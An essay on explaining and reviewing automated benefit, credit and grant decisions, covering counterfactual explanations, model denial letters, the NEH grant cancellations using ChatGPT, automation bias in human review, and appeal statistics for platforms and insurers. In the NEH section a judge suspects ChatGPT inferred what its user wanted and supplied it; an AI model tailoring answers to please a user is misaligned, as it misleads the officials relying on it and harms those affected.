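Some applicants can do nothing to change a denial. Public housing agencies must permanently exclude a household if any member has a conviction for making methamphetamine on the premises of federally assisted housing, according to eCFR's *Admission* rules. Arunkumar V treated facts such as this conviction and citizenship as unchangeable. On that basis, among denials with several reasons, no recourse existed in 45 percent for food assistance, 70 percent for student aid and 86 percent for public housing. The study counted every possible combination of facts equally, so these figures don't show how many real applicants are in this position. It also did not measure whether models tell people that nothing they do would change the result.

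Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, suggest that when a model's prediction is fixed in this way, a lender could withhold the explanation and alert the developers or a regulator. Alerting them is sensible, since a model that rejects every applicant of a certain age may be unlawful. But the lender should still give the reason, because an applicant who can't change a fact may be able to show that the lender got it wrong. The letter should also say plainly that reapplying won't help and explain how to dispute the record.

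The housing rules show another gap between a fact in a file and something a person can do. The formal definition lets assets and home ownership change separately, but eCFR's *Definitions* for federal housing programmes includes the value of a home that the family could legally sell in its net assets. If the family sells the home, the bar on homeowners no longer applies, but the proceeds still count towards the asset limit. If they give it to a relative, its value still counts, because the agency includes property that an applicant gave away, or sold below market value, in the two years before applying. A model given only two checkboxes, "assets over limit" and "owns a home", could give advice that meets the formal definition but leaves the family ineligible.

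### Counterfactual explanations and their critics

Telling people what would have changed the outcome is an older idea than these models. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed explaining an automated decision by describing a slightly different case that would have gone the other way. In their example, a lender refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 and tells him he would have got the loan if he earned £45,000. They wanted such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better result next time, without requiring the lender to reveal how its model works.

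Wachter and colleagues' ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that most later work has followed them in looking for the closest alternative case. A correctly computed counterfactual cannot fail the way Gemma's answer did, because by definition the alternative case gets approved. For the housing family, it would have to change both the assets and the home. Wachter and colleagues allowed for changes to several facts at once, and often preferred to offer people a choice of alternatives. But somebody has to compute the counterfactual from the decision rule, and a language model that is just asked for one may get it wrong, as the three small models did.

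A correct counterfactual can still mislead, because the smallest change that would reverse a decision may not involve the most important reason for it. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, warn that an explanation built around what is easiest to change could conceal a decision based largely on race. The loan refusal in the first section is an example. The applicant was refused because of her contract, credit history and postcode together, so changing any one of them would have been enough to get the loan. A letter that mentioned only the contract would tell her how to get the loan but hide the role of her postcode, which is her strongest ground for a complaint.

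Barocas and colleagues find that the "principal reasons" required by American credit law show an applicant what counted against her, whereas a counterfactual shows her what to do next. The CFPB lets lenders choose principal reasons by finding where the applicant fell furthest below the average. That method identifies her largest shortfalls and may leave out a small one that she could fix within a month.

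Their other objections concern what happens when people act on the advice:

- An applicant who finds a better-paid job to raise her income also resets her length of employment, which may cancel the gain.
- A lender's formula may treat $5,000 of extra income as equal to another year in the job while a competitor's uses $10,000, so the two could recommend different changes to the same person. Neither figure reflects how hard the change would be for her.
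- More of something may help only up to a point. A model could favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five.
- The lender may retrain its model before she reapplies. Barocas and colleagues note that Wachter's team therefore wanted the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise.

The last of these objections is the hardest to answer, because a person may spend a year on a change that no longer counts. A binding promise would be fair to her, but it would make a lender keep using its old model even after finding a serious fault in it. A promise that expires, perhaps after six months, seems a reasonable compromise. Some of the objections are weaker for fixed eligibility rules. The asset limit is a published number that doesn't depend on anyone's formula, and lower assets always help. But the first objection still applies in full, as the sale of the home shows.

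Cheon and colleagues tried to make the credit lists more useful. Lenders often choose reasons with tools such as LIME or SHAP, which estimate how much each fact contributed to a score. In one of their examples, SHAP picked out four facts about a refused borrower, but changing any one of them alone would not have led to approval. They instead score each fact by the share of possible changes to it that would lead to approval. Suppose a 24-year-old has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve her with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor would always lead to approval, so that scores 1, while her age scores 0 because no change to it would.

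Cheon and colleagues' method changes one fact at a time, allowing for its direct effects on other facts. For the housing family, neither reducing its assets nor selling its home is enough on its own, so both facts would score 0 even though a route to approval exists. Cheon and colleagues recommend warning the person that they may need to make several changes together.

That problem also limits how far anyone can shorten a list of reasons. The CFPB's guideline of at most four reasons suits a score in which forty factors each count a little. But if five rules each bar an applicant and the letter lists only four, she can fix those four problems and still be denied under the fifth rule. For such rules, the CFPB's commentary requires a lender to disclose the specific factor that triggered the automatic denial, such as a bankruptcy.

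Nobody has yet shown how much difference a full list of reasons makes to real applicants. Arunkumar V reports that in user studies by Upadhyay and colleagues (2025), plain reasons helped people obtain recourse as often as counterfactuals did, but each denial had only one reason. Arunkumar V then tested six language models as applicants whose denials had several reasons. Models told only one reason chose changes that addressed every reason in 1 to 4 percent of trials, compared with 11 to 96 percent when they were given the full list. People may behave differently, and might phone the office to ask whether there were other reasons.

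### How much of a rule to disclose

Giving people every reason for a denial also reveals more about the rules. For example, a thief with a stolen password might try to open a company's payroll file and be refused because the account lacks the right role, the laptop is not registered and the request came at night. A full explanation would show the thief what to change. Arunkumar V accepts this risk for access control but argues that the balance is different for benefits, where an applicant who is told only one of three reasons may lose months on applications that were bound to fail.

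It also matters whether the rule is already public and whether meeting its condition fulfills its purpose. Public housing agencies must display their selection policies and give applicants copies on request, so a complete denial letter reveals nothing secret. A family that actually reduces its assets has done what the rule requires, whereas someone who splits a suspicious payment in two has only avoided detection.

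Giving one reason at a time offers limited protection, because a thief who can fix one problem and try again will learn the same three rules from three refusals. Meanwhile, an honest applicant may wait months between attempts. A company worried about probing would do better to limit the number of attempts and alert somebody after a few failures. It can tell the user that more than one condition is unmet and that the file's owner can arrange access. A real employee then knows whom to ask, and a thief would have to talk to a person to get access.

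The danger with a scoring model is that people could reconstruct it. Barocas and colleagues point out that offering many counterfactuals, or a tool that lets applicants try out changes, can eventually reveal enough to copy the model. They also warn that partial disclosure gives the lender power, because it chooses what to leave out. For instance, a lender could explain how to get a loan at a high interest rate without mentioning what would have qualified the applicant for a lower one. Barocas and colleagues would at least require lenders to disclose how they select the reasons. Lenders can do this without exposing the model, and it would let a regulator spot a method that favours the lender.

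### Two notices for the same family

Many agencies will soon face cases like the housing family's. The US housing department (HUD) will enforce the asset rules at most public housing agencies from 1 January 2027, according to its *Public Housing Agency Compliance Deadline for Sections 102 and 104* (2026). The asset limit also rises with inflation, from $105,574 in 2026 to $109,797 in 2027 according to Navigate Housing's *2027 HOTMA Adjustments*, so an agency that copied "$100,000" from the regulation would give families an outdated figure.

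Both notices below are invented. The poor one is accurate, and probably typical of what a small model would write for an audit log:

> We have denied your application for public housing because your net family assets exceed the limit (24 CFR 5.618). You may reapply if your circumstances change.

The better notice gives both reasons and states that there are no others, so the family knows everything it has to address. It shows the figures so that the family can spot an error. It lists the exceptions to the homeowner rule, because the family may already qualify for one without knowing it, and warns which obvious fixes won't work. Federal regulations in the eCFR also require the agency to offer an informal hearing to an applicant who asks for one.

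> **We denied your application for public housing on 12 January 2027**
>
> There are two reasons, and we can admit you only if neither applies. We checked the other eligibility rules and found no further reason.
>
> **1. Your assets are above the limit.** The limit for 2027 is $109,797. We counted $165,000: $70,000 in savings and $95,000 for your home after the likely costs of selling it. That is $55,203 over the limit.
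>
> **2. You own a home that your family could live in.** This reason does not apply if:
>
> - you are offering the home for sale;
> - a co-owner who is not part of your household lives there;
> - you already receive certain federal housing assistance for the home; or
> - someone in your family is a victim of domestic violence, dating violence, sexual assault or stalking. You can confirm this yourself, and we will keep it confidential.
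>
> It also does not apply if you can show us that the home is too small, is unsafe and not easily repaired, does not meet a family member's disability needs, is too far from work or school, or is somewhere you may not legally live.
>
> **Before you sell or give anything away**, we recommend speaking to a housing adviser. We can give you the names of free ones. Offering your home for sale removes only reason 2. The home, or the money you get for it, still counts towards the limit in reason 1. If you give away money or property, or sell it for less than it is worth, we will still count the difference for two years.
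>
> **If you think we are wrong**, you can tell us which fact or figure is incorrect and send any documents you have. You can also ask for an informal hearing, with or without new documents. For either, you can call Ana Ruiz at this office or reply to this letter.
>
> If you apply again, we will use the limit and the facts that apply on that date.

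## When a person signs a decision that the AI reasoned

The better housing notice tells the family to call Ana Ruiz. Her name gives them someone to talk to, but it doesn't show that she opened their file or that the reasons in the letter are hers. A model may have weighed the application and written every word. Her signature makes her and her agency answerable for the refusal, but whether she also made the decision depends on what she did before signing.

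### How 1,400 humanities grants ended

An American court examined a case like this in 2026. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds research, archives, museums and books. Normally, experts and staff assess each application, a council of private citizens makes a recommendation, and the agency's chair decides. In early April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), the Authors Guild and others sued, and Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for them on 7 May 2026. Her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

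President Trump had ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) went through the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to DEI as high, medium, low or not applicable. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two employees of DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, then took over. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government before or assessed a humanities project.

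Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel among those that the staff had rated "not applicable". He pasted the short description of each one from a spreadsheet into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no and to explain itself in under 120 characters, which is about 20 words. He didn't define DEI, and he testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT understood the term. These are some of the grants that ChatGPT linked to DEI:

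| What the grant paid for | ChatGPT's reason, in short |
|---|---|
| A history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes | The industry influenced officials to favour plastics |
| A complete edition of the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome | It helps people understand Roman history and law |
| Repairs to the oldest Dutch colonial building in Albany, New York | It celebrates Dutch colonial architecture and culture |
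| Digital copies of Boston Pops concert broadcasts | It shares valuable cultural heritage |
| A documentary on Jewish women's slave labour in the Holocaust | It covers gender-based violence and amplifies marginalised voices |

McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what Fox was looking for and supplied it. That is possible, but the wording of the question may be enough to explain the answers, since almost any humanities project relates "at all" to somebody's culture. ACLS has published the spreadsheet of answers, so others can give a model the same descriptions with a better question and compare the results.

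Fox merged ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings and sent the lists to the acting chair, Michael McDonald, without telling him where the rationales came from. McDonald replied on 1 April that projects with no DEI component should keep their funding, but he added that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. Fox sent termination notices from an address outside the agency, with a signature that McDonald had not typed. On 3 April he reported that 1,208 of the 1,220 notices to organisations had gone out that night. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived.

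The grantees never saw ChatGPT's reasons. In one version of the notice, DOGE told them that their grants no longer served the agency's needs and broke the terms of the grant agreement. It added that the agency was redirecting its funds to further the president's agenda. The notice cited an order about shrinking the bureaucracy and did not mention DEI. The people repairing the house in Albany could not have known that Dutch colonial architecture had counted against them.

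### Who answers for the text, and who thought it

The government's lawyers argued that if the grants were sorted by viewpoint, ChatGPT did it. McMahon rejected this, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question, set the criterion and adopted the answers. She pointed out that most lawyers caught citing cases invented by AI apologise, though they could make the same excuse.

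Fox had called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step". But neither he nor the government could name one grant he had kept after reading ChatGPT's rationale and disagreeing with it. He and Cavanaugh had never opened the applications. McMahon found no evidence that either of them had meaningfully reviewed whether the rationales made sense.

She was right about responsibility. If officials could disown whatever a model wrote for them, they would have good reason to give it their least defensible decisions. But an official can be responsible for a reason without having held it. When lawyers later questioned Fox about the Holocaust documentary, he defended the classification by saying the film was about marginalised women's voices. He may have meant it, but people readily defend choices they didn't make, as the participants in the switched-photograph experiment did. His testimony therefore can't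 show that he had thought about the film before he cancelled its grant.

It is also unclear how much difference ChatGPT made. McMahon found that DOGE had terminated 1,057 grants solely because they were marked as related to DEI, so a "Yes" from ChatGPT was enough to end a grant. But DOGE also cancelled hundreds of grants that had no such mark, apparently because the previous administration had awarded them, so a "No" would have saved few.

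The ruling is a narrower precedent on AI than the facts suggest. McMahon held that the terminations violated the First Amendment, because they punished grantees for their perceived views, and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. She also held that no statute gave DOGE the power to end NEH grants. Her ruling does not bar officials from using ChatGPT or require them to check what it writes. If Fox had read every application carefully and cancelled the same grants for the same reasons, he would still have lost. The lack of review mattered as evidence because it helped show that each grant was cancelled because of its DEI label rather than its merits.

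That evidence was missing from the 27 documents the government first produced as its complete record, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. After McMahon ruled in December 2025 that the record was incomplete, the government produced about 3,700 more documents.

The government appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, on 6 July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* lists equal protection among the questions before that court. Meanwhile, the agency is reinstating the grants to comply with the order, according to NEH's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for Reinstated Awards*. The scholarly societies have appealed separately over closed offices and programmes, and ACLS expected the court to hear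 that appeal on 29 May 2026.

### The duty to consider a case oneself

Older cases deal more directly with officials who sign decisions that others have reasoned. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the first of the Supreme Court's decisions on the Kansas City stockyards, the agents alleged that the Secretary of Agriculture had fixed their fees without reading the evidence or the briefs, relying instead on what his staff told him. Chief Justice Hughes held that if this was true, the agents had not had the hearing the law required, because "the one who decides must hear". An examiner could still take the evidence and subordinates could sift and analyse it, as long as the Secretary considered and appraised it himself.

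When the case went back, the Secretary testified that he had read the agents' brief and dipped into a record of more than 10,000 pages. In 1938 the Supreme Court struck down his order because officials on the government's side had prepared his findings and the agents had never had a fair chance to answer them. The Court did not fault him for reading so little. The same objection applies when an AI model drafts the findings, and the person affected could see the draft and reply to it before the official signs.

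The duty to consider is hard to enforce in the United States because the later *Morgan* ruling largely stops lawyers from asking officials what they read. Australian courts have enforced it more strictly. In 1994 Robert Tickner, the minister for Aboriginal affairs, banned a bridge to Hindmarsh Island in South Australia for 25 years to protect a place sacred to Ngarrindjeri women. The law required him to consider the submissions attached to an expert's report. Some were in sealed envelopes and meant to be read only by women, so he left them to a woman on his staff. In *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), the Federal Court set the ban aside. Chief Justice Black wrote that considering a submission takes "an active intellectual process". Staff could sort and summarise submissions for the minister, but he had to consider them himself.

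In an earlier Australian case, *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986), a department briefed its minister on a land claim without passing on a mining company's correction about the location of a uranium deposit. The High Court held that a minister may rely on a summary, but if the summary omits an important fact that the law requires him to consider, he has failed to consider that fact and his decision is invalid.

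A model's draft summarizes the file and adds a conclusion. In tests, Nevada's tool for unemployment appeals sometimes missed documents. Under the *Peko-Wallsend* rule, an official who carefully studied a draft that omitted a document could still make an invalid decision, because she never saw that document.

### Must a human do the reasoning?

Pasquale wants humans to do the reasoning in most contested decisions, both because he worries about rubber-stamping and because he thinks people should be able to challenge the reasons they are given. A claimant who disagrees with a referee can argue with her, and the referee has to defend her view or change it. A model can generate a reply, but it has nothing at stake in the exchange.

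Ascher and Lewis reach a related conclusion by deriving a minimum level of human involvement in agency decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act. The Act offers some support for this, because in formal hearings the employee who hears the evidence must normally also make the first decision. But that rule does not apply to the informal procedures agencies use for most grants, licences and claims. The Act also does not bind the states, which run unemployment insurance. A legal minimum based on the Act would therefore not cover many of the decisions for which agencies are now buying AI.

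On a third view, a decision should be judged by its stated reasons, whoever drafted them. Ministers sign letters written by civil servants and judges issue opinions drafted by their clerks, so signing a model's draft is nothing new. Courts have even accepted drafts from much less neutral sources, as in *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), where the trial judge had asked the winning side's lawyer to draft the court's findings. The Supreme Court criticised adopting such drafts word for word, but said that the findings are still the judge's own and that an appeal court should overturn them only if they are clearly wrong.

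In *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Centre* (2013), a judge had copied 321 of the 368 paragraphs in his judgment almost entirely from the winning side's submissions. Canada's Supreme Court held that copying alone does not invalidate a judgment. The challenger must show that a reasonable observer would conclude that the judge had not put his mind to the issues.

These cases support the third view less than they seem to. In *Anderson*, the judge had announced the result and outlined his reasons before the lawyer wrote anything, and the other side had been able to object to the draft. In *Cojocaru*, the judge had rejected some of the winning side's arguments, which was evidence that he had thought about them. Both courts could accept words a lawyer had written because there were signs that the judge had made the decision himself. A clerk who drafts an opinion has also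 read the file, and can tell the judge if a case is harder than it looks.

The third view works well enough for decisions that nobody disputes. If a claimant missed a deadline by a month and offers no excuse, it hardly matters who wrote the reasons. The view fails when the outcome depends on whom to believe or how much weight to give an argument, because a model can write a respectable reason for either result and a court can't tell whether anyone chose between them. In those cases Pasquale is right to insist on a person, but that person helps only if she notices when the model is wrong.

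### How often reviewers catch a wrong recommendation

Several experiments have measured this by giving people advice that the researchers knew was wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. In the main set of 40 scans, 12 suggestions were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
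|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the best group of doctors was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Ordinary reviewers may do worse than any of these doctors. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, paid testers let through most of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions.

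A reviewer who can check an AI's explanation may still miss its errors. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), with 457 American clinicians who diagnosed patients with breathing failure. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73 percent of the time. A good model raised that by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with an explanation. The researchers also built biased models, one of which tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Biased advice lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without an explanation and by 9.1 points with one, a difference that could easily be chance. The explanations were heat maps of the X-ray, and most clinicians didn't recognize that the models were biased even when the maps highlighted parts of the image that had nothing to do with the illness.

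Written explanations can be worse than none. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found the same effect with language models in an experiment with 308 people. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

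In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI's advice. Explanations reduced people's reliance on wrong advice when the maze was hard and the explanation made the advice much quicker to check. A person can check a highlighted route by seeing whether it reaches the exit or hits a wall. A paragraph on why a claimant was dismissed for misconduct offers no such check unless it cites the page of the transcript where the employer gives that reason. An agency should therefore care much more about whether drafts cite the file precisely than about how well they read.

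These experiments are limited because few participants faced any consequences for a mistake, and wrong advice was usually far more common than it would be from a good tool. People may also trust software no more than they trust colleagues. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. This finding is a fair objection to treating a clerk's draft as safe to sign and a model's as unsafe. But a model can produce enough drafts in a day to leave each reviewer only minutes per case, while a clerk produces a few a week.

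### Nevada's five minutes

In Nevada's unemployment appeals, a referee signs or revises the ruling that an AI tool recommends. *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* (Todd Feathers, Gizmodo, 2024) reports the agency director's promise that no ruling would go out without human review. A lawyer who represents claimants replied that the review would have to be very cursory to save the time the agency hoped for. The agency has since begun rolling out the tool.

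The time allowed for each ruling supports the lawyer's view. The agency hoped to spend five minutes on each one, and most people read about 1,200 words in that time. An hour of testimony comes to about 9,000 words. A referee who starts from the draft can read it and perhaps a page or two of evidence. She can notice an odd sentence or a wrong citation of a familiar law, but she can't notice that the tool left out the claimant's best document.

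But a referee who conducted the hearing herself has watched the witnesses and may know the result before the tool writes anything. Five minutes could then be enough to check that the draft matches her decision. The same software could save her typing or replace her judgement, depending on whether she decides before or after she sees its recommendation.

An agency can control that order by having the referee enter the result and her main reason, in two lines, before the software shows her its draft. The judge in *Anderson* did something close to this when he announced his decision before the lawyer drafted the findings. There is some experimental support too. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's advice, including having them decide first. Together, these methods reduced reliance on wrong advice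 more than ordinary explanations did, although participants liked them less. Referees may well resent the extra step, and the agency would lose some of the time saved by using the software.

### Telling adoption from rubber-stamping

Official assurances that a human reviews every case are worth little without figures. An agency or company usually has those figures already, because its software logs when people open a file, how long they keep it open and what they change.

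| Sign | Suggests that the official adopted the reason | Suggests a rubber stamp | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Enough to read the disputed parts of the file | Less than it takes to read the draft | She may have heard the case earlier, or left a file open over lunch |
| Rate of disagreement | Close to the tool's known error rate | Far below it | A small sample may contain few errors |
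| Edits | Changes to facts, grounds or results | None, or only to wording | She may have had good reason to agree |
| Access to the file | She opened the claimant's evidence and arguments | She saw only the draft or a short description | Opening a document is not reading it |

The time a person spent on a decision is easiest to use as evidence of whether they considered it in extreme cases. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims flagged by software over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), Australia's Federal Court set aside two visa cancellations because the minister had spent at most 43 minutes on the two decisions and could not have properly considered the papers in that time.

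Somebody has to measure how often the tool is wrong before a low rate of disagreement can show whether referees are catching its mistakes. Suppose an independent check finds the wrong result in 5 percent of drafts. A thousand drafts would then contain about 50 mistakes, and referees who changed only five results would have caught at most a tenth of the mistakes. If the tool were wrong in only 0.5 percent of drafts, the same five changes might have caught all of them.

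All four signs pointed the same way in the humanities case. Two men cancelled more than 1,400 grants in about three weeks, could not name a rationale they had rejected, used ChatGPT's wording unchanged and never opened an application. Most cases will be less clear, and officials who know their employer counts minutes and edits can fake a careful review by leaving files open and changing a few adjectives.

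Planted mistakes test whether reviewers check the AI's drafts, and the test is relatively hard to fake. An operator can occasionally slip in a draft with a known error, such as a missing document or a reason that the evidence contradicts, and stop it before it reaches anyone. The errors have to be as subtle as the tool's real ones, and reviewers should know that the practice exists. Their signatures are evidence that they check the drafts if they catch most of the errors. If they miss most of them, the operator should stop telling people that a person made the decision, and should accept the duties that come with an automated one.

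## Reviewing verdicts: appeals, fresh decisions and audits of the system

An applicant who appeals against a refusal usually wants a different answer or, failing that, a better explanation. The reviewer may be a supervisor, an outside body or a judge, and has the letter, the record and sometimes the model. The reviewer can uphold the verdict on the recorded reason, send the case back for a fresh decision, or decide it directly.

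### What to do with a defective reason

Upholding the verdict makes sense when the recorded reason is lawful, fits the file and passes the tests described earlier. If the letter left out part of that reason, the reviewer can correct the letter. But if she finds a better ground that the record doesn't mention, a refusal on that ground is her own new decision, and the applicant should be able to respond to that ground before she decides.

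Sending a case back, as courts do under *Chenery*, can help when a person decides it, because they may reconsider. A model given the same file and instructions will mostly give the same verdict. The lender's model in the earlier example refused the unchanged application in 18 of 20 runs, so sending the case back would probably produce a second refusal, perhaps better worded. The reviewer should specify what has to change before the case is decided again. The operator might remove the postcode from the file, correct a misreading of the policy or give the case to a person who hasn't seen the first verdict.

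Deciding the case anew is usually quickest for the applicant, if the reviewer has the authority and the full file. But nobody has to find out why the model went wrong, so the next applicant with the same facts may get the same refusal.

| What the reviewer finds | What she should do |
|---|---|
| The recorded reason is lawful, fits the file and passes the tests | Uphold the verdict on that reason |
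| The reason fails a test, but another ground might justify the refusal | Start a fresh decision and let the applicant answer the new ground |
| Nobody recorded a reason | Decide anew, or send the case to someone who can |
| A forbidden ground made the difference | Set the verdict aside, correct the system and look for similar cases |
| The checker wrongly approved something irreversible | Compensate the people harmed and correct the system, since no new verdict can undo the action |

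### Why a rerun is a new decision

If an operator responds to an appeal by running the case through the model again, the new explanation sent to the applicant is for the second run. It may not explain the original verdict, even if both verdicts are the same, because the model may have reached them in different ways.

An operator can also rerun a case until the model gives the reason the operator wants. Suppose the lender's model refuses the file in 90 percent of runs, and one refusal in ten cites the temporary contract. Each run then has a 9 percent chance of producing the ground the lender's lawyer wants, and 20 runs have a 1 − 0.91²⁰, or about 85 percent, chance of producing it at least once. A lender that reran the case privately and disclosed only one result could support almost any ground that the model sometimes gives.

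According to Ogletree Deakins' *Provides additional participant protection and administrative burden*, before an American group health plan can reject an internal appeal on a new or additional rationale, it must give the claimant that rationale early enough for her to respond. This is a good way to handle new reasons, and an operator could treat every explanation from a rerun the same way.

A reviewer can still get evidence about the old verdict by rerunning the case with one fact changed, as long as she ignores the new explanations. But if the provider has updated the model and nobody can run the old version, she is testing a different model.

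A new decision from an updated model, whether a refusal or an approval, doesn't show whether the first refusal was justified. An approval may only mean that the new version is more lenient. If an agency refuses a benefit claim in March and its updated model approves the same claim in September, whether the claimant is owed six months of payments depends on whether she qualified in March. To find out, somebody has to apply the March rules to the March facts, which rerunning the claim in September doesn't do by itself.

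Operators should therefore keep the old version available for as long as people can appeal, or get the provider to promise this in the contract. If the old version is gone and there is real doubt about the recorded reason, the operator should bear the consequences and have a person decide the case again from the start.

### Appeals against social media platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act has created one of the largest appeal systems for decisions that software often makes. A user who receives a statement of reasons can first complain to the platform. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms have reversed 30 percent of the 165 million decisions users appealed this way.

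Users can also go to a certified dispute body outside the platform. Its decisions are not binding, but platforms must engage with it in good faith. One body covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and three other platforms. Its staff look at the post and decide whether the platform followed its own policies, which is close to deciding the case anew. For example, a Czech photographer challenged Facebook's removal of an artistic nude in which the nipples were blurred, as the rules required. The body disagreed with the removal, and Facebook restored the photo about three months after the complaint.

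Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives this body's results for the year to March 2026. The success rate depends heavily on what one counts:

| Measure | Decisions | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform overturned, where staff could review the content | 1,714 | 2,907 | 59% |
| Platform overturned, including decisions by default | 9,092 | 10,285 | 88% |
| Platform overturned after a review, as a share of all decisions | 1,714 | 10,285 | 17% |

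The body can decide for the user by default when a platform doesn't supply the content within 30 days. This happened 7,378 times, mostly when users challenged an account suspension. Some platforms said they couldn't find the post behind the suspension, and others sent only the user's profile text. The user formally wins in these cases, but nobody learns whether the suspension was justified. Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute* shows that an earlier report from the same body also combined defaults with wrong decisions in its headline figure of "over three-quarters" overturned.

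A ruling for the user may also change nothing. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report results from User Rights, the German dispute body where Eder and Russo work. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 percent of concluded cases, and in 72.1 percent of those that got a substantive legal review. Complainants got what they wanted in 69 percent of cases against TikTok but fewer than 7 percent of those against Meta's platforms.

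Unlike most appeal routes, the system lets people challenge approvals. Someone who reported a post can appeal if the platform leaves it up. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 63 percent of decisions to leave content up after reviewing it, compared with 52 percent of removals.

### Appeals against insurance refusals

American health insurers often require patients to get approval before treatment. Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run for people on the federal Medicare programme, received nearly 53 million such requests in 2024 and refused 4.1 million. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the refusals and won 80.7 percent of those appeals, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*.

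The health department's inspector general looked at requests for short stays in skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after leaving hospital. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) found that 19 insurers refused 12 percent of these requests in June 2024. Patients appealed 18 percent of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95 percent of those. For appealed refusals by naviHealth, a contractor owned by UnitedHealth, the reversal rate was 97 percent.

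The lawsuit *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* concerns nH Predict, an AI tool from naviHealth. The plaintiffs allege that the tool has a 90 percent error rate, on the grounds that about nine in ten refusals were reversed on appeal, DistilINFO reports. UnitedHealth replies that only medical directors make coverage decisions, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. In 2026 the court let the plaintiffs seek evidence about the tool because plan documents had stated that clinicians would decide (Chipman and Graham, 2026, *AI in insurance coverage decisions*).

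A newer programme, WISeR, uses AI to assess requests under traditional Medicare in six states. The digital rights group EFF sued for the programme's records and found that two of the companies running it had refused more than 20,000 requests in three months. Medicare requires a clinician to review every refusal. But Medicare pays the companies for refusals unless an appeal reverses them, and poor quality scores reduce the payments by only 5 to 10 percent. If WISeR patients appealed and won as often as Medicare Advantage patients did in 2024, a company would lose its payment on about 9 percent of its refusals.

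### What a reversal rate can show

The alleged 90 percent error rate covers only appealed refusals. At the inspector general's rates, patients would appeal 180 of every 1,000 nursing refusals and win 171, and nobody would review the other 820. The share of refusals that were mistakes could then be anywhere from about 17 percent, if all 820 were correct, to 99 percent, if all 820 were wrong. The appeals alone cannot narrow that range, because people who appeal may have stronger cases, more helpful doctors or more energy than those who don't.

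A random sample of refusals can narrow the estimate of the error rate. In an earlier investigation, the inspector general drew 250 refusals at random from a week in June 2019, at 15 of the largest insurers. Reviewers could assess 247 of them and found that 13 percent of those requests had met Medicare's coverage rules, according to Mondaq's *HHS OIG Report on Prior Authorizations Under Medicare Advantage*. Treating these cases as a simple random sample gives a range of about 9 to 18 percent. The sample covered many kinds of care in a different year, so it can't correct the nursing figures, but it does show how far a general error rate may lie below a reversal rate.

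Reversal rates also depend on how the appeal works. In 2025 large insurers reversed 67 percent of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47 percent in Medicaid plans for people on low incomes and 43 percent in the federal insurance marketplace, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. This may make insurers consider appeals more carefully, so a high reversal rate may partly reflect a better appeal process.

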